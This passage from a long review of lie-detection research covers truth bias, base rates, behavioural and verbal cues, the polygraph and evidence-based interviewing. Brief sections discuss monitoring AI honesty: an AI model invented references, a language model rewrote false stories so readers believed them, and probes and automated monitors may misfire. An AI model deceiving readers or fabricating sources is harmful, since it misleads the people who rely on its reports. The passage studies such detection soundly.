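A 2013 finding by Charles Bond and colleagues is awkward for Street's theory. In their experiment, what each speaker stood to gain perfectly revealed who was lying. People who knew only this judged almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to just under 80% when they could also see how the speakers behaved. If people adapted sensibly to the information available, they would have ignored the behaviour. Street replies that the theory doesn't cover how people combine two pieces of evidence about the same statement. That is fair, but it excludes a good deal of real lie detection.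 The dispute remains open. *Lie–truth judgments*, a joint paper by Levine and Street (2024), compares the two theories.

### How the share of lies changes accuracy

Whatever causes truth bias, its effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Park and Levine published the formula in 2001:

overall accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

With the pooled rates of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, it gives:

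- half the messages true: 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%
- nine in ten true: 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 59.6%
- one in ten true: 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 47% = 48.4%

The judges' scores rise with the share of true messages because they are better at recognising truths than lies, even though their skill stays the same. Someone who answered "true" every time would score 90% when nine messages in ten were true, but would catch no lies. That strategy outscores the average judge whenever more than about 55% of messages are true.

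Suppose someone hears 100 messages, of which 90 are true. Believing all of them means ten mistakes. The average judge makes about 40, doubting 35 of the truths and missing five of the lies. The judge catches about five lies, but wrongly doubts seven or eight truths for each one caught. This tradeoff is poor in ordinary conversation, where most lies are trivial, but it could be worthwhile if a single missed lie would be disastrous.

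The formula assumes that the share of lies doesn't affect accuracy on truths or accuracy on lies. Levine and colleagues tested this in 2006 and found that overall accuracy changed linearly with the share of lies, as the formula predicts. The assumption is most plausible when judges don't know how common lies are. On Street's account, both accuracy rates would shift once people realised that most speakers were lying.

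Levine and Serota (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, reexamined Bond and DePaulo's data to study truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of using equal numbers of truths and lies, as nearly all the experiments do. Lies are much less common than that in most conversations. The average accuracy of 54% therefore depends partly on the researchers' decision to use an equal split, and it poorly predicts how often a judge will be right elsewhere.

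### What suspicion does

One way to counter too much belief is to warn people, as McCornack and Levine did in a 1990 experiment that Rachel Kim and Levine repeated in 2011. Suspicion made people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, and Levine reports that the gains and losses averaged out. A warning gives people no new information about who is lying, so it only makes them say "lie" more often about everyone.

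In signal detection terms, suspicion shifts the criterion but does not change sensitivity (d′). The table shows how this shift affects overall accuracy. The trusting judge has the pooled average rates, while the neutral and suspicious judges are hypothetical, with the same sensitivity but different criteria.

| Judge | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall, half true | Overall, nine in ten true | Overall, one in ten true |
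|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 61% | 47% | 54% | 60% | 48% |
| Neutral | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Suspicious | 47% | 61% | 54% | 48% | 60% |

In an experiment with equal numbers of truths and lies, these judges would be equally accurate overall. The suspicious judge does much worse than the trusting one when lies are rare and much better when lies are common. Personality seems to have a similar effect. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* describes research in which generally more trusting people showed more truth bias but were neither better nor worse at detecting lies.

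In two experiments reported in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel and colleagues (2020) made some participants trusting and others distrustful. The trusting participants rated liars as more deceitful than truth-tellers (d = 1.07). The distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful (d = 0.89 in the first experiment and 2.09 in the second). Stel and colleagues attributed this partly to distrustful people relying more on false beliefs about how liars behave.

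Levine objects that this mechanism can't produce the result. Averted gaze and similar behaviours are nearly unrelated to lying, so relying on them should lead to about chance accuracy, but these participants were consistently wrong. Levine considers the choice of speakers a likelier cause, since a small sample can easily contain awkward honest people and smooth liars. Stel and van Dijk (2021) reply in *Response* that distrust reduced accuracy on both truths and lies. Levine's explanation seems more probable, because effects this large are far outside the range found in hundreds of other experiments. Settling the question would require repeating the experiment with many more speakers.

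AI judges can also favour one verdict. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged whether people were lying. It did best on statements about feelings towards friends, with 57.7% accuracy and a marked truth bias (71.7%). In interviews about cheating, it judged that more than three quarters of the interviewees had cheated and were lying about it. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. Newer models may behave differently, but this result is a reason to test any automated monitor at the base rate of lying it will face in use.

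### Predictions for when the speaker is a machine

Truth-default theory describes people listening to other people, so its implications for AI are still predictions. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI and misinformation, starting with students who used references that an AI had made up. Levine argues that most information is accurate enough to rely on, and that people don't consider whether a claim is true unless something triggers the question. They can therefore accept false claims without questioning them. Levine regards fact-checking as the gold standard for finding out whether a claim is accurate.

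On this theory, someone reading a fluent, plausible report from an AI system would usually accept it without deciding to trust the system. A contradiction, a failed test or an apparent motive to lie could make the reader doubt it. But many readers will see no reason for software to lie, so the apparent motive that made students doubt denials of cheating would often be missing. Some people won't know that they are dealing with AI. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it.

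The case for believing by default is also weaker for AI output. It rests on most people being honest, whereas the reliability of AI output depends heavily on the system and the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that in one test on scientific topics with a broad consensus, only 0.6% of the references ChatGPT gave were invented, considerably fewer than earlier studies had found. Someone who learned to trust a chatbot on those topics might reasonably, but wrongly, trust it on other topics too.

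Street's theory suggests that readers' expectations about AI would matter more. People who had heard a lot about chatbots inventing facts would doubt good answers along with bad ones. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes a pooled analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people judging online information rejected true claims more often than they accepted false ones. That result fits Street's theory better than the idea that people have a fixed bias towards belief. But people asked to rate claims are already thinking about accuracy, so the analysis is only weak evidence of what they accept when nobody asks them to judge.

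An experiment could help separate the theories by giving reviewers a set of AI reports, some false, without mentioning honesty. If Levine is right, few reviewers would raise doubts until something in a report prompted them to. If Street is right, their doubts should depend on how reliable they already thought the system was, at least where the reports themselves offered little evidence.

Fact-checking would help under either theory, because it doesn't require anyone to sense that a system is lying. But it doesn't distinguish lies from honest errors, and *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that some lies, such as those about a person's opinions, concern nothing a fact-checker could look up. An AI system's statements about its own aims may have the same problem, but its claim to have run a test can usually be checked.

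## Why does behaviour give so little away?

Researchers have measured the behaviour of liars and honest people for decades and found only small differences, and several that once looked large have shrunk or vanished. It still seems reasonable to expect lying to show, since a liar may be frightened or thinking hard, and people who suspect a lie often look for signs of nerves. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes a survey of beliefs about lying in 58 countries. In 51 of them, the most common belief was that liars avoid eye contact.

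Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, calls most explanations of how lies show in behaviour "cue theories". According to these theories, lying puts people in a different psychological state from telling the truth, and this state changes their behaviour, so an observer can detect lies by watching for the changes. The theories differ on which state matters. Paul Ekman emphasises emotions, such as fear of being caught, guilt, or delight at fooling someone. Aldert Vrij emphasises mental effort, since a liar may have to invent a story and keep it consistent. Other theories add bodily arousal or the strain of trying to look honest.

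Levine complains that these theories are hard to refute. If a study finds no cues, Ekman's supporters can say that the stakes were too low. A more basic objection is that honest people can be in the same state as liars. An innocent suspect in a police interview may also be frightened, thinking hard and anxious to be believed. Bella DePaulo argued in 1992 that liars and truth-tellers are both mostly trying to make a good impression. If so, their behaviour should differ very little.

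### What the cues are worth

DePaulo and colleagues' *Cues to Deception* (2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues. The table gives its results for six of the most-studied cues. A positive d means liars showed more of the behaviour. The last column gives the best accuracy a judge could reach from that cue alone, if half the statements were lies and the scores for lies and truths followed bell curves of equal width.

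| Cue | Difference between lies and truths (d) | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 50% |
| Response length | −0.03 | 51% |
| Posture shifts | 0.05 | 51% |
| Vocal pitch | 0.21 | 54% |
| Appearing nervous | 0.27 | 55% |
| Number of details | −0.30 | 56% |

Researchers had measured eye contact in 32 studies and response length in 49, so a lack of data can't explain the results near zero. Of the 26 cues measured in at least ten studies, only eight differed significantly between lies and truths, none by more than 0.30. Six of those eight also varied significantly between studies. An interviewer who notices a high voice or few details therefore learns very little about whether the person is lying.

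### Why the effects shrank

Behavioural cues to deception once seemed much stronger. In a 1981 meta-analysis, vocal pitch had an effect size (d) of 2.26, which would have let a judge classify about 87% of statements correctly from pitch alone. By 2003, the estimate for pitch had fallen to 0.21. Over the same period, the estimate for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39, and the estimate for shrugging fell from 0.48 to 0.04.

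Levine found the same pattern among the cues in the 2003 analysis: the more often researchers had studied a cue, the smaller its average effect. This is odd, because more data should make a real effect easier to confirm without making it smaller. The findings can also be unstable. Hand movements had a d of 0.00 across 29 studies in the 2003 analysis, but 0.38 across five studies in a smaller analysis published four years later.

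Small studies and selective publication could produce this pattern. Suppose a cue is unrelated to lying, and many research teams each test it on 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers. With so few people, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant, and about one study in 20 will reach that by chance. If journals publish only those studies, readers will see a large effect where none exists. A study with 200 people in each group needs a d of only about 0.20, so the average published effect shrinks as larger studies and null results appear.

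*Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) examined this possibility using data from cue research and Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates large numbers of artificial studies. Luke concluded that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power (a poor chance of detecting a real effect) may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) summarises other problems Luke identified. Raters have a lot of freedom in how they code a behaviour, and there are signs that researchers leave out non-significant results. The simulations show that such practices could have inflated the effects, but not how much of any particular effect, such as the drop in vocal pitch, they account for.

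Levine also suspects that many cues are real but local, so that a behaviour that signals lying in one set of recordings signals honesty in another. The idea came partly from a 2005 training experiment in which Levine and colleagues taught some judges four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, taught others four cues that it had found useless, and left a third group untrained. The judges taught the supposedly valid cues did worst. When the researchers coded the recordings, they found that three of those four cues did distinguish lies from truths, but in the opposite direction to the one they had taught.

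The recordings came from only two speakers, who each told four lies and four truths. The cues that differed significantly between lies and truths did so by 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations, while the two speakers differed from each other by 0.41 to 2.72 on seven of the eight cues. If people in general vary this much, a stranger's fidgeting mostly reflects how much that person usually fidgets. Two speakers are too few to show how often a cue reverses direction from one person to another, but such reversals would explain why averages move towards zero as researchers study more people in more situations.

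### Wrong cues or weak cues?

Judges might do badly because they rely on the wrong cues, such as averted gaze, and overlook better ones, or because good cues barely exist. Teaching them better cues would help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second, because there would be few to teach.

Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments based on uncertain signs, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms. They first used 153 samples of speakers to work out which behaviours make people seem deceptive. Judges relied on gaze much less than people claim in surveys. Eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with seeming deceptive. The correlation was much stronger for coming across as incompetent (0.59) and for communicating things that seemed inconsistent (0.49).

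Hartwig and Bond then compared these results with the data that DePaulo and colleagues had collected on actual lying. Across 57 cues, the behaviours that made people seem deceptive tended to be the ones that accompanied lies (a correlation of 0.59). In 25 samples where researchers had measured both actual and perceived deception in the same speakers, the correlation was 0.72. Judges mostly erred by giving cues too much weight. The number of details, for example, correlated −0.20 with lying but −0.37 with seeming to lie. On average, behaviours were nearly three times as strongly related to judgments of lying as to lying itself.

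The lens model puts these findings into one equation:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy here means the correlation between whether people lied and whether judges thought they did, not percent correct. The 0.36 measures how well a combination of cues predicts who is lying, and the 0.63 measures how well one predicts whom judges will disbelieve. The match, 0.93, measures how closely those two sets of predictions agree. If judges had weighted the cues exactly by their real value, the match would be 1, and accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23.

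Cues are much more informative in other kinds of judgment. In 249 lens-model studies on subjects other than lying, cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80, and judges' answers had an average correlation of 0.56 with the right answer.

The 0.93 should be treated with some caution, because Hartwig and Bond inferred it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies. Their calculation also assumes that what the cues fail to predict about lying is unrelated to what they fail to predict about the judgments. If the two are related as much as they typically are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect matching would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so weak cues still look like the main problem. Hartwig and Bond conclude that increasing the differences between liars and truth-tellers, as some questioning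 methods try to do, would help more than teaching people which cues are valid.

### Combining cues

Combining cues may predict lying somewhat better than relying on the strongest one. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 samples, containing 26,866 messages, in which researchers had used two or more cues to predict statistically who was lying. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the truth. Most of that came from the strongest cue in each study, which alone had an average correlation of 0.43, and studies with more cues did no better than studies with few.

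A formula nearly always fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data. Hartwig and Bond applied a standard correction for this, which reduced the correlation to 0.42. They then estimated that such formulas would judge 67.9% of new messages correctly, compared with the 54% that people manage.

Hartwig and Bond also found little evidence that serious lies are easier to detect. The predictions worked about as well for highly motivated speakers (0.55) as for those with no special motivation (0.54), and strong emotion made no significant difference. They suggest that a tense situation affects honest people as much as liars. However, only 16 of the samples involved high motivation, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

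Levine accepts that individual studies find cues that distinguish liars from truth-tellers, but doubts that the same cues will work in other studies. A statistical program that is given data on who lied and can weight ten cues to fit will usually find a combination that separates the liars, partly by fitting chance features of those speakers and that situation. Researchers could check whether a formula holds up by building it on one set of statements and testing it on another, but Levine says they seldom do.

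The 67.9% figure is not conclusive, because it comes from a correction formula, not a test on new messages. The formula corrects for chance differences in which speakers and statements a study includes, but it can't correct for a cue that indicates lying among students talking about a film and honesty among suspects talking about a theft. A detector trained on one kind of AI lie could fail on another kind for the same reason.

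A formula for spotting lies, published by Leanne ten Brinke and Stephen Porter in 2012, has since been properly tested. It came from their study of people who had publicly pleaded for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had murdered that relative. UBC's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* lists the four cues they used: a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words, and tentative language such as "maybe". Together, these predicted whether a plea was honest with 90% accuracy.

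Ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) tested the cues on new cases in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. Only some of the cues reappeared, and UBC reports that the behaviours overall predicted honesty no better than chance. FORRT's *Cry me a river*, an entry in a database of attempts to repeat earlier studies, lists the outcome as "mixed", which is fair for the individual cues but not for the formula, which failed.

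Low stakes can't explain this failure, since the liars were hiding a murder. However, Markey (2022) found that in emergency calls reporting homicides, deceptive callers showed more emotional cues than honest ones. High-risk situations may well make some lies more visible. But ten Brinke's first results also looked strong, so someone should test Markey's cues on new calls before any police force relies on them.

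### What people say

The content of an account has proved more reliable than most other cues to deception. Someone describing a real event can usually say where things were, what people said to each other and what went wrong. A liar has to invent these details, and an investigator could check each one.

Psychologists have built scoring systems around this idea. Criteria-based content analysis began as a way to assess children's statements about sexual abuse, and its 19 criteria include quoted conversation, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. In another method, reality monitoring, raters look for the sights, sounds, places and times that people tend to include when they describe real memories. Verena Oberlader and colleagues pooled 56 studies of such methods in 2016 and found that true and invented accounts differed by a g of 1.03 (g is d with a correction for small samples).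 By the same bell-curve calculation, a difference of this size would allow about 70% accuracy.

This is a large effect for lie detection, but results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. The methods also require trained scorers and a fairly long account in the speaker's own words, and there is no agreed cutoff score for separating true accounts from false ones.

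Verbal cues can also fail to replicate. In one study, ferry passengers who told the truth about their travel plans mentioned more specific times than those who lied. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* (Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues, 2018) repeated the study with closely matched procedures and found no difference. The sample was slightly smaller than ideal, but the statistical analysis favoured no effect.

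In the nine studies of *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) had people judge written statements, transcripts, recorded interviews or live interviews. People who could use any cue they liked performed at chance, while those who judged only how detailed the account was could tell lies from truths better than chance. This makes sense if most other cues are nearly worthless, because a judge who also considers those cues may give too little weight to the useful one.

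Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, reanalysed the last two studies above and confirmed the accuracy result for only one of them. Someone using the rule also needs some idea of how much detail to expect, because an honest person may remember little, and a liar can describe a real event and change only the part that matters. It is also unclear whether people apply their own ideas about verbal cues well. Participants in *I Told You So!* (2026) associated 10 of 17 verbal cues with deception, and these beliefs were related to how well they recognised truths but not lies.

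Judging by detail would be least reliable against a liar who can easily invent it. In one experiment, a language model rewrote made-up autobiographical stories to seem truthful to human readers. People could then no longer tell them from true stories, even when they judged by detail alone. The rule depends on invention being hard work for people, so it may be of little use for judging text written by an AI.

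### Reading the body instead

A person who can control their face and words may still be unable to stop themselves sweating. The polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. In the most widely used procedure, the examiner compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with their reactions to questions that make most people uneasy, such as whether they have ever stolen anything. Stronger reactions to the crime questions count as evidence of lying. But the polygraph measures arousal, and an innocent person may also react strongly to those questions for fear of being falsely accused and sent to prison.

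In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents do well above chance but well below perfection, at least with people who haven't learned how to beat them. It also considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would wrongly fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Unlike polygraphs, probes that read an AI's internal activity don't measure arousal, but they could also produce far more false alarms than correct detections if lies were rare.

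In the concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959, an examiner checks whether a suspect recognises details that only the culprit and the police should know. Each question lists several options, such as possible murder weapons, and only one is correct. Someone who knows the details should react more strongly to the correct options. An innocent person has no reason to, so with six questions and five options each, their chance of reacting most strongly to the correct option every time is 1 in 15,625.

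Ewout Meijer and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis found a d of 1.55 for skin conductance, far larger than anything in the table of behavioural cues. Most of that evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers can make sure guilty participants have noticed the right details and innocent ones have not heard them. Outside the laboratory, a culprit may forget what the weapon looked like, and an innocent person may have read about it in the news. The test detects knowledge rather than lying, so it could also pick out a witness who saw the murder and recognises the weapon. The police also can't use it unless they already have independent evidence about what happened.

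## Which ways of questioning and checking do expose human liars?

The most successful methods compare what someone says with facts that the questioner already has or can find out. In a Swedish trial, police trainees who had learned one such method judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for trainees who hadn't. Results this good depend on having independent evidence and revealing it at the right moment. The concealed information test also needs independent evidence. But innocent people sometimes confess when interrogators put enough pressure on them.

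### How people discover lies

Bond and DePaulo's point that people mostly discover lies later, from evidence or other people, comes from a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues. The study asked college students to recall a lie they had detected, and the liars were mostly friends, partners and relatives. Some students had instead detected the lie because it conflicted with something they already knew, or because the liar confessed. *How people [try to] detect lies in everyday life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) cites a pooled analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the clues people mentioned came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself. One later study did not find this difference.

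Surveys of this kind cover only what worked, so they miss whatever else people tried. Sánchez and colleagues instead had 25 students complete an online form whenever they thought they had caught someone lying to them face to face. Over ten weeks the students reported 67 lies, and in 41 cases they had suspected nothing until the truth came out. When they did suspect a lie, 14 of the 44 strategies they listed involved reading the person's behaviour. But of the 19 strategies they named as most useful, only four involved behaviour, while 14 involved looking for other information.

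These studies are better evidence of how people obtain proof than of how well each method works. People can't report lies they never discovered, and someone who wrongly doubts a nervous friend may never learn of the mistake. In the diary study, nobody checked whether the 67 statements were lies. Asking people how they discovered a lie may also understate the role of the liar's behaviour, which could have made them suspicious enough to look for evidence.

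Experience doesn't seem to change what people believe about lying. In a 2015 study by Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero, people mostly mentioned behaviour when asked how to detect lies. But when the same people were then asked how they had detected a particular lie, they mostly mentioned other evidence.

### What background knowledge adds

Experiments can measure how much outside information helps, because the experimenter knows who lied. J. Pete Blair and colleagues ran eight such experiments in 2010, summarised by Sánchez and colleagues. People judging only by the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, compared with 75% for those who also knew something relevant about the situation. In a 2001 study, students who watched interviews about matters on their own campus were right 69% of the time, according to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015),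 which summarises a review by Levine.

The experimenters decided how revealing the information would be, so these figures don't measure the value of context in general. In Charles Bond's 2013 experiment, people scored nearly perfectly when they knew the speakers' incentives, which gave away the answer, while people who saw only the speakers' behaviour scored 51%. Less revealing information will help less. But the results show that ordinary people can use good information when they have it, which makes their poor scores in other experiments look less like a lack of ability.

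Investigators can ask questions, but the judges in most experiments can only watch. Jarrett (2014) reports that Levine and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in the research and predicted that experts would do well if they could question people themselves.

However, being free to ask questions is not enough to expose liars. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, gave 30 police officers a case file and a map, and let each of them interrogate a student who might have taken part in a mock drug deal. The officers had almost 22 years' experience on average and could ask whatever they liked. They judged 56.7% of the students correctly, the same as when they watched a recording of a colleague's interrogation. The officers differed widely in how many questions they asked, what kind, and how often they interrupted.

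The type of question seems to matter more. Levine describes a 2014 field experiment in which airport security agents trained for two weeks, either to spot suspicious signs or to question passengers about the content of their accounts. Mock passengers with false stories then went through screening. The agents who looked for signs caught 3% of them, and those who asked questions caught about two-thirds. These are hit rates, so they don't show how many honest travellers each group suspected.

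Levine's review reports a best accuracy of 77% for expert questioning. It also warns that a badly designed question can make an honest person hesitate, which observers may mistake for a sign of lying.

### Strategic Use of Evidence

Hartwig and colleagues at Gothenburg developed Strategic Use of Evidence, in which the interviewer holds evidence back until the suspect has given an account to compare it with. The method relies on guilty suspects' tendency to leave out incriminating facts when they describe what they did, and to deny them when asked. Innocent suspects usually mention these facts, because they have less to hide and expect the truth to be enough.

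An interviewer who reveals the evidence at the start loses this difference, because a guilty suspect can then make up a story that fits the evidence. Many interviewers do reveal it at the start, and some police manuals recommend doing so. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that overwhelming people with evidence early often leads to unreliable statements and makes it easier for liars to be convincing.

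The following example is invented, but it uses the theft from Hartwig's experiments. Someone has stolen money from a briefcase in a shop. A witness saw a man called Erik in the shop, and his fingerprints are on the briefcase. He may be the thief, or he may be a customer who moved the briefcase to reach something behind it. The interview has four steps:

1. The interviewer prepares by listing the evidence and the innocent explanations for it. Erik might have moved the briefcase, or handled it on another day.
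2. She asks Erik to describe his day in his own words. She doesn't mention the witness or the fingerprints.
3. She asks specific questions that cover the evidence without revealing it. Which shops did he go into? Did he see any bags there, and did he touch one? Has he ever handled a briefcase like this? His answers close off the innocent explanations one at a time. If he says he has never been in the shop, he can't easily claim later that he moved the briefcase out of his way.
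4. She discloses the evidence and asks him to explain it.

A guilty Erik will probably have said he was somewhere else. When he hears about the fingerprints, he can either stick to his story, which conflicts with the evidence, or change it and contradict himself. An innocent Erik will probably have mentioned the briefcase already, so the fingerprints confirm his account.

In later versions of the method, interviewers also disclose each piece of evidence gradually. *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use of evidence* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool called the Evidence Framing Matrix. It sorts the ways of presenting one piece of evidence by how strong the source sounds and how specific the description is. Erik's interviewer might first say she has information placing him near the shop, and only later mention fingerprints on the briefcase.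 Each stage gives a liar another chance to commit to a story that the next stage contradicts.

Hartwig's main test, published in 2006, involved 82 police trainees. Half received about three hours of training, including videos and practice on each other. Each trainee then read a short case file and interviewed one mock suspect. Both guilty and innocent suspects had touched the briefcase, so the evidence applied to all of them and could not by itself identify the thieves.

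| | Trained interviewers | Untrained interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects judged to be lying | 86% | 55% |
| Innocent suspects judged truthful | 85% | 57% |
| All suspects judged correctly | 85.4% | 56.1% |

These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.1 for the trained group and 0.3 for the untrained group. The trained group was also better at recognising innocent suspects, so the training cannot simply have made people more suspicious. The untrained group had case files too, so most of the gain must have come from how the trained group used the evidence. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, but truth-tellers did not.

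The 85.4% is imprecise, however, because it comes from 35 correct judgments out of 41, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 93%. The people who developed the method also ran the trial, and their innocent suspects had no embarrassing secret to protect. A real innocent suspect might deny having been in a shop to hide an affair.

Delaying disclosure of the evidence helps less on its own. In an earlier experiment by Hartwig, students watched recordings of interviews in which the interviewer revealed the evidence at either the beginning or the end. They judged about 62% of suspects correctly after late disclosure and 43% after early disclosure. Part of that difference comes from the early-disclosure group scoring below chance, which may have been bad luck.

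*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) supports the basic mechanism. Across the studies it pooled, guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and they did so more after late or gradual disclosure than after early disclosure. But it found signs that smaller studies tended to report larger differences, so the true differences may be smaller than the averages, as happened with behavioural cues. An interviewer also has to notice the contradictions and interpret them correctly, which these averages don't measure.

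A recent experiment by Li and colleagues gives more tentative support for the training. They assigned 78 laypeople to instruction in the method, instruction plus practice on suspects simulated by a language model, or no training. Each then interviewed a person who was lying or telling the truth. Training led interviewers to draw more contradictions from liars. Those who had also practised on simulated suspects judged more accurately than the untrained group, but their advantage over people who received only instruction was not robust.

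### Why consistent stories can mislead

Liars often prepare a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct an event from memory each time they describe it, so they remember new details, forget old ones and correct mistakes. The Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall called this the difference between repeating and reconstructing. A story that never changes may therefore have been prepared, although many people believe that liars contradict themselves and honest people don't.

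Consistency can mean four different things. Suppose Anna and Ben are suspected of a burglary on Tuesday and claim they were having lunch together at the time.

| What the investigator compares | Example of a conflict | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one account | Anna says she left at one o'clock, then that she paid the bill at half past | A liar can keep a short, simple story straight |
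| Accounts one person gives at different times | On Friday Anna mentions a phone call that she left out on Wednesday | Honest memories change between tellings |
| Accounts from different suspects | Anna says they sat by the window, and Ben says by the bar | Liars can agree on a story, and honest people notice different things |
| An account and the evidence | The restaurant was closed on Tuesday | The evidence may be wrong, or the liar may already know about it |

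The most useful sign of lying is usually a conflict between a statement and the evidence, called statement-evidence inconsistency, because Anna and Ben can control what they say but not when the restaurant was open. Li and colleagues report that police officers also consider such conflicts the best sign of lying. Suspects who change their story during an interview are more likely to be lying than telling the truth, but most liars stick to what they said first.

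Investigators can learn more from comparing suspects' accounts if they interview the suspects separately and ask questions they haven't prepared for. In 2009, Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested this on pairs of people who claimed to have had lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there, while others had only prepared the story. The liars' answers to predictable questions matched about as well as those of honest pairs. Their answers matched less well than those of honest pairs when the interviewer asked about the layout of the room or the order of events, or had them draw the restaurant. Using these differences, the researchers could classify up to 80% of the participants correctly.

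The 80% figure was the best result among several measures in one experiment. The questions also have to be about things an honest person would probably remember. Two friends who really had lunch together might well disagree about the colour of the curtains, and an investigator could mistake their poor memory for a lie.

### Details that someone could check

When an interviewer asks for detail, a liar's vague story may seem suspicious, but a precise one gives the interviewer more to check. The verifiability approach is therefore to count the details an investigator could check, such as a card payment, a phone call or the name of someone who was present. The prediction is that truth-tellers will offer more of these details than liars.

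*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars did (d = 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). This difference is larger than for any well-studied behavioural cue. Even so, by the same bell-curve calculation used for those cues, a judge who relied on checkable details alone would be right only about 60% of the time. The paper found no clear evidence that liars compensated by adding uncheckable details.

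The difference was much larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, but smaller when participants had an incentive to seem credible. The smaller difference is a problem for police because real suspects usually have a strong incentive to seem credible. The meta-analysis recommends larger samples and replications by independent teams.

Counting checkable details also makes rather limited use of them, because investigators can check them. If Anna says she paid for lunch by card, an investigator can look for the payment. A missing payment would be much better evidence against her than a low count of details. The experiments mostly measure the details people offer, so the d of 0.49 does not include anything investigators might learn by checking them.

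### The dispute over mental effort

If lying takes mental effort, as Vrij theorizes, an additional task should leave liars less able to keep their story convincing. For example, an interviewer might ask someone to describe the events in reverse order. Vrij's cognitive approach combines such tasks with encouraging people to say more and asking unexpected questions.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of the approach, including 14 that compared it directly with ordinary interviewing:

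| | Cognitive approach | Ordinary interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on truths | 67% | 57% |
| Accuracy on lies | 67% | 47% |
| Total accuracy | 71% | 56% |

The total accuracy for the cognitive approach is higher than its accuracy on either truths or lies. That would be impossible if all three figures came from the same judgments, so they must average different sets of results. Averaging the rates for truths and lies gives 67% against 52%, so the apparent gain is still 15 points.

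In *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (2018), Levine and colleagues argued that the analysis had mixed different kinds of outcome, benefited from abnormal comparison groups, and included unreliable data. When they reanalysed it with people's judgments separated from classifications by statistical formula, they found a much smaller advantage for the cognitive approach. Separating the two seems sensible, because an interviewer can't use a formula that hasn't been developed yet.

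Vrij, Blank and Fisher (2018) rejected all three criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results*. They said they had averaged results for sound statistical reasons, and that whether a comparison group looks abnormal depends on the benchmark. They also pointed out that in Levine's own figures, the link between unreliable data and higher accuracy was not significant (p = 0.16). This weakens the criticism but doesn't rule out a link, especially with so few studies.

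In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) reviewed 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants and found that naive observers averaged only 52% accuracy, according to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*. This figure deserves less weight than the journal results because it comes from a news report and covers only one group of observers. Still, it suggests that a harder interview may be of little use to people who don't know what to look for in the answers. Vrij's handbook chapter on the cognitive approach also discusses the need for clear rules for deciding when an answer indicates a lie.

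The gain from mental load is probably real in some studies but smaller than 15 points in practice. It is also hard to tell which of the three techniques produces it. Encouraging people to talk could help even if lying took no extra effort, because it gives the interviewer more to check. Hartwig's results suggest that an additional task may be unnecessary. Liars found the interviews more mentally demanding than truth-tellers did when the interviewer was trained to use evidence, but not when the interviewer was untrained.

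### How interrogation produces false confessions

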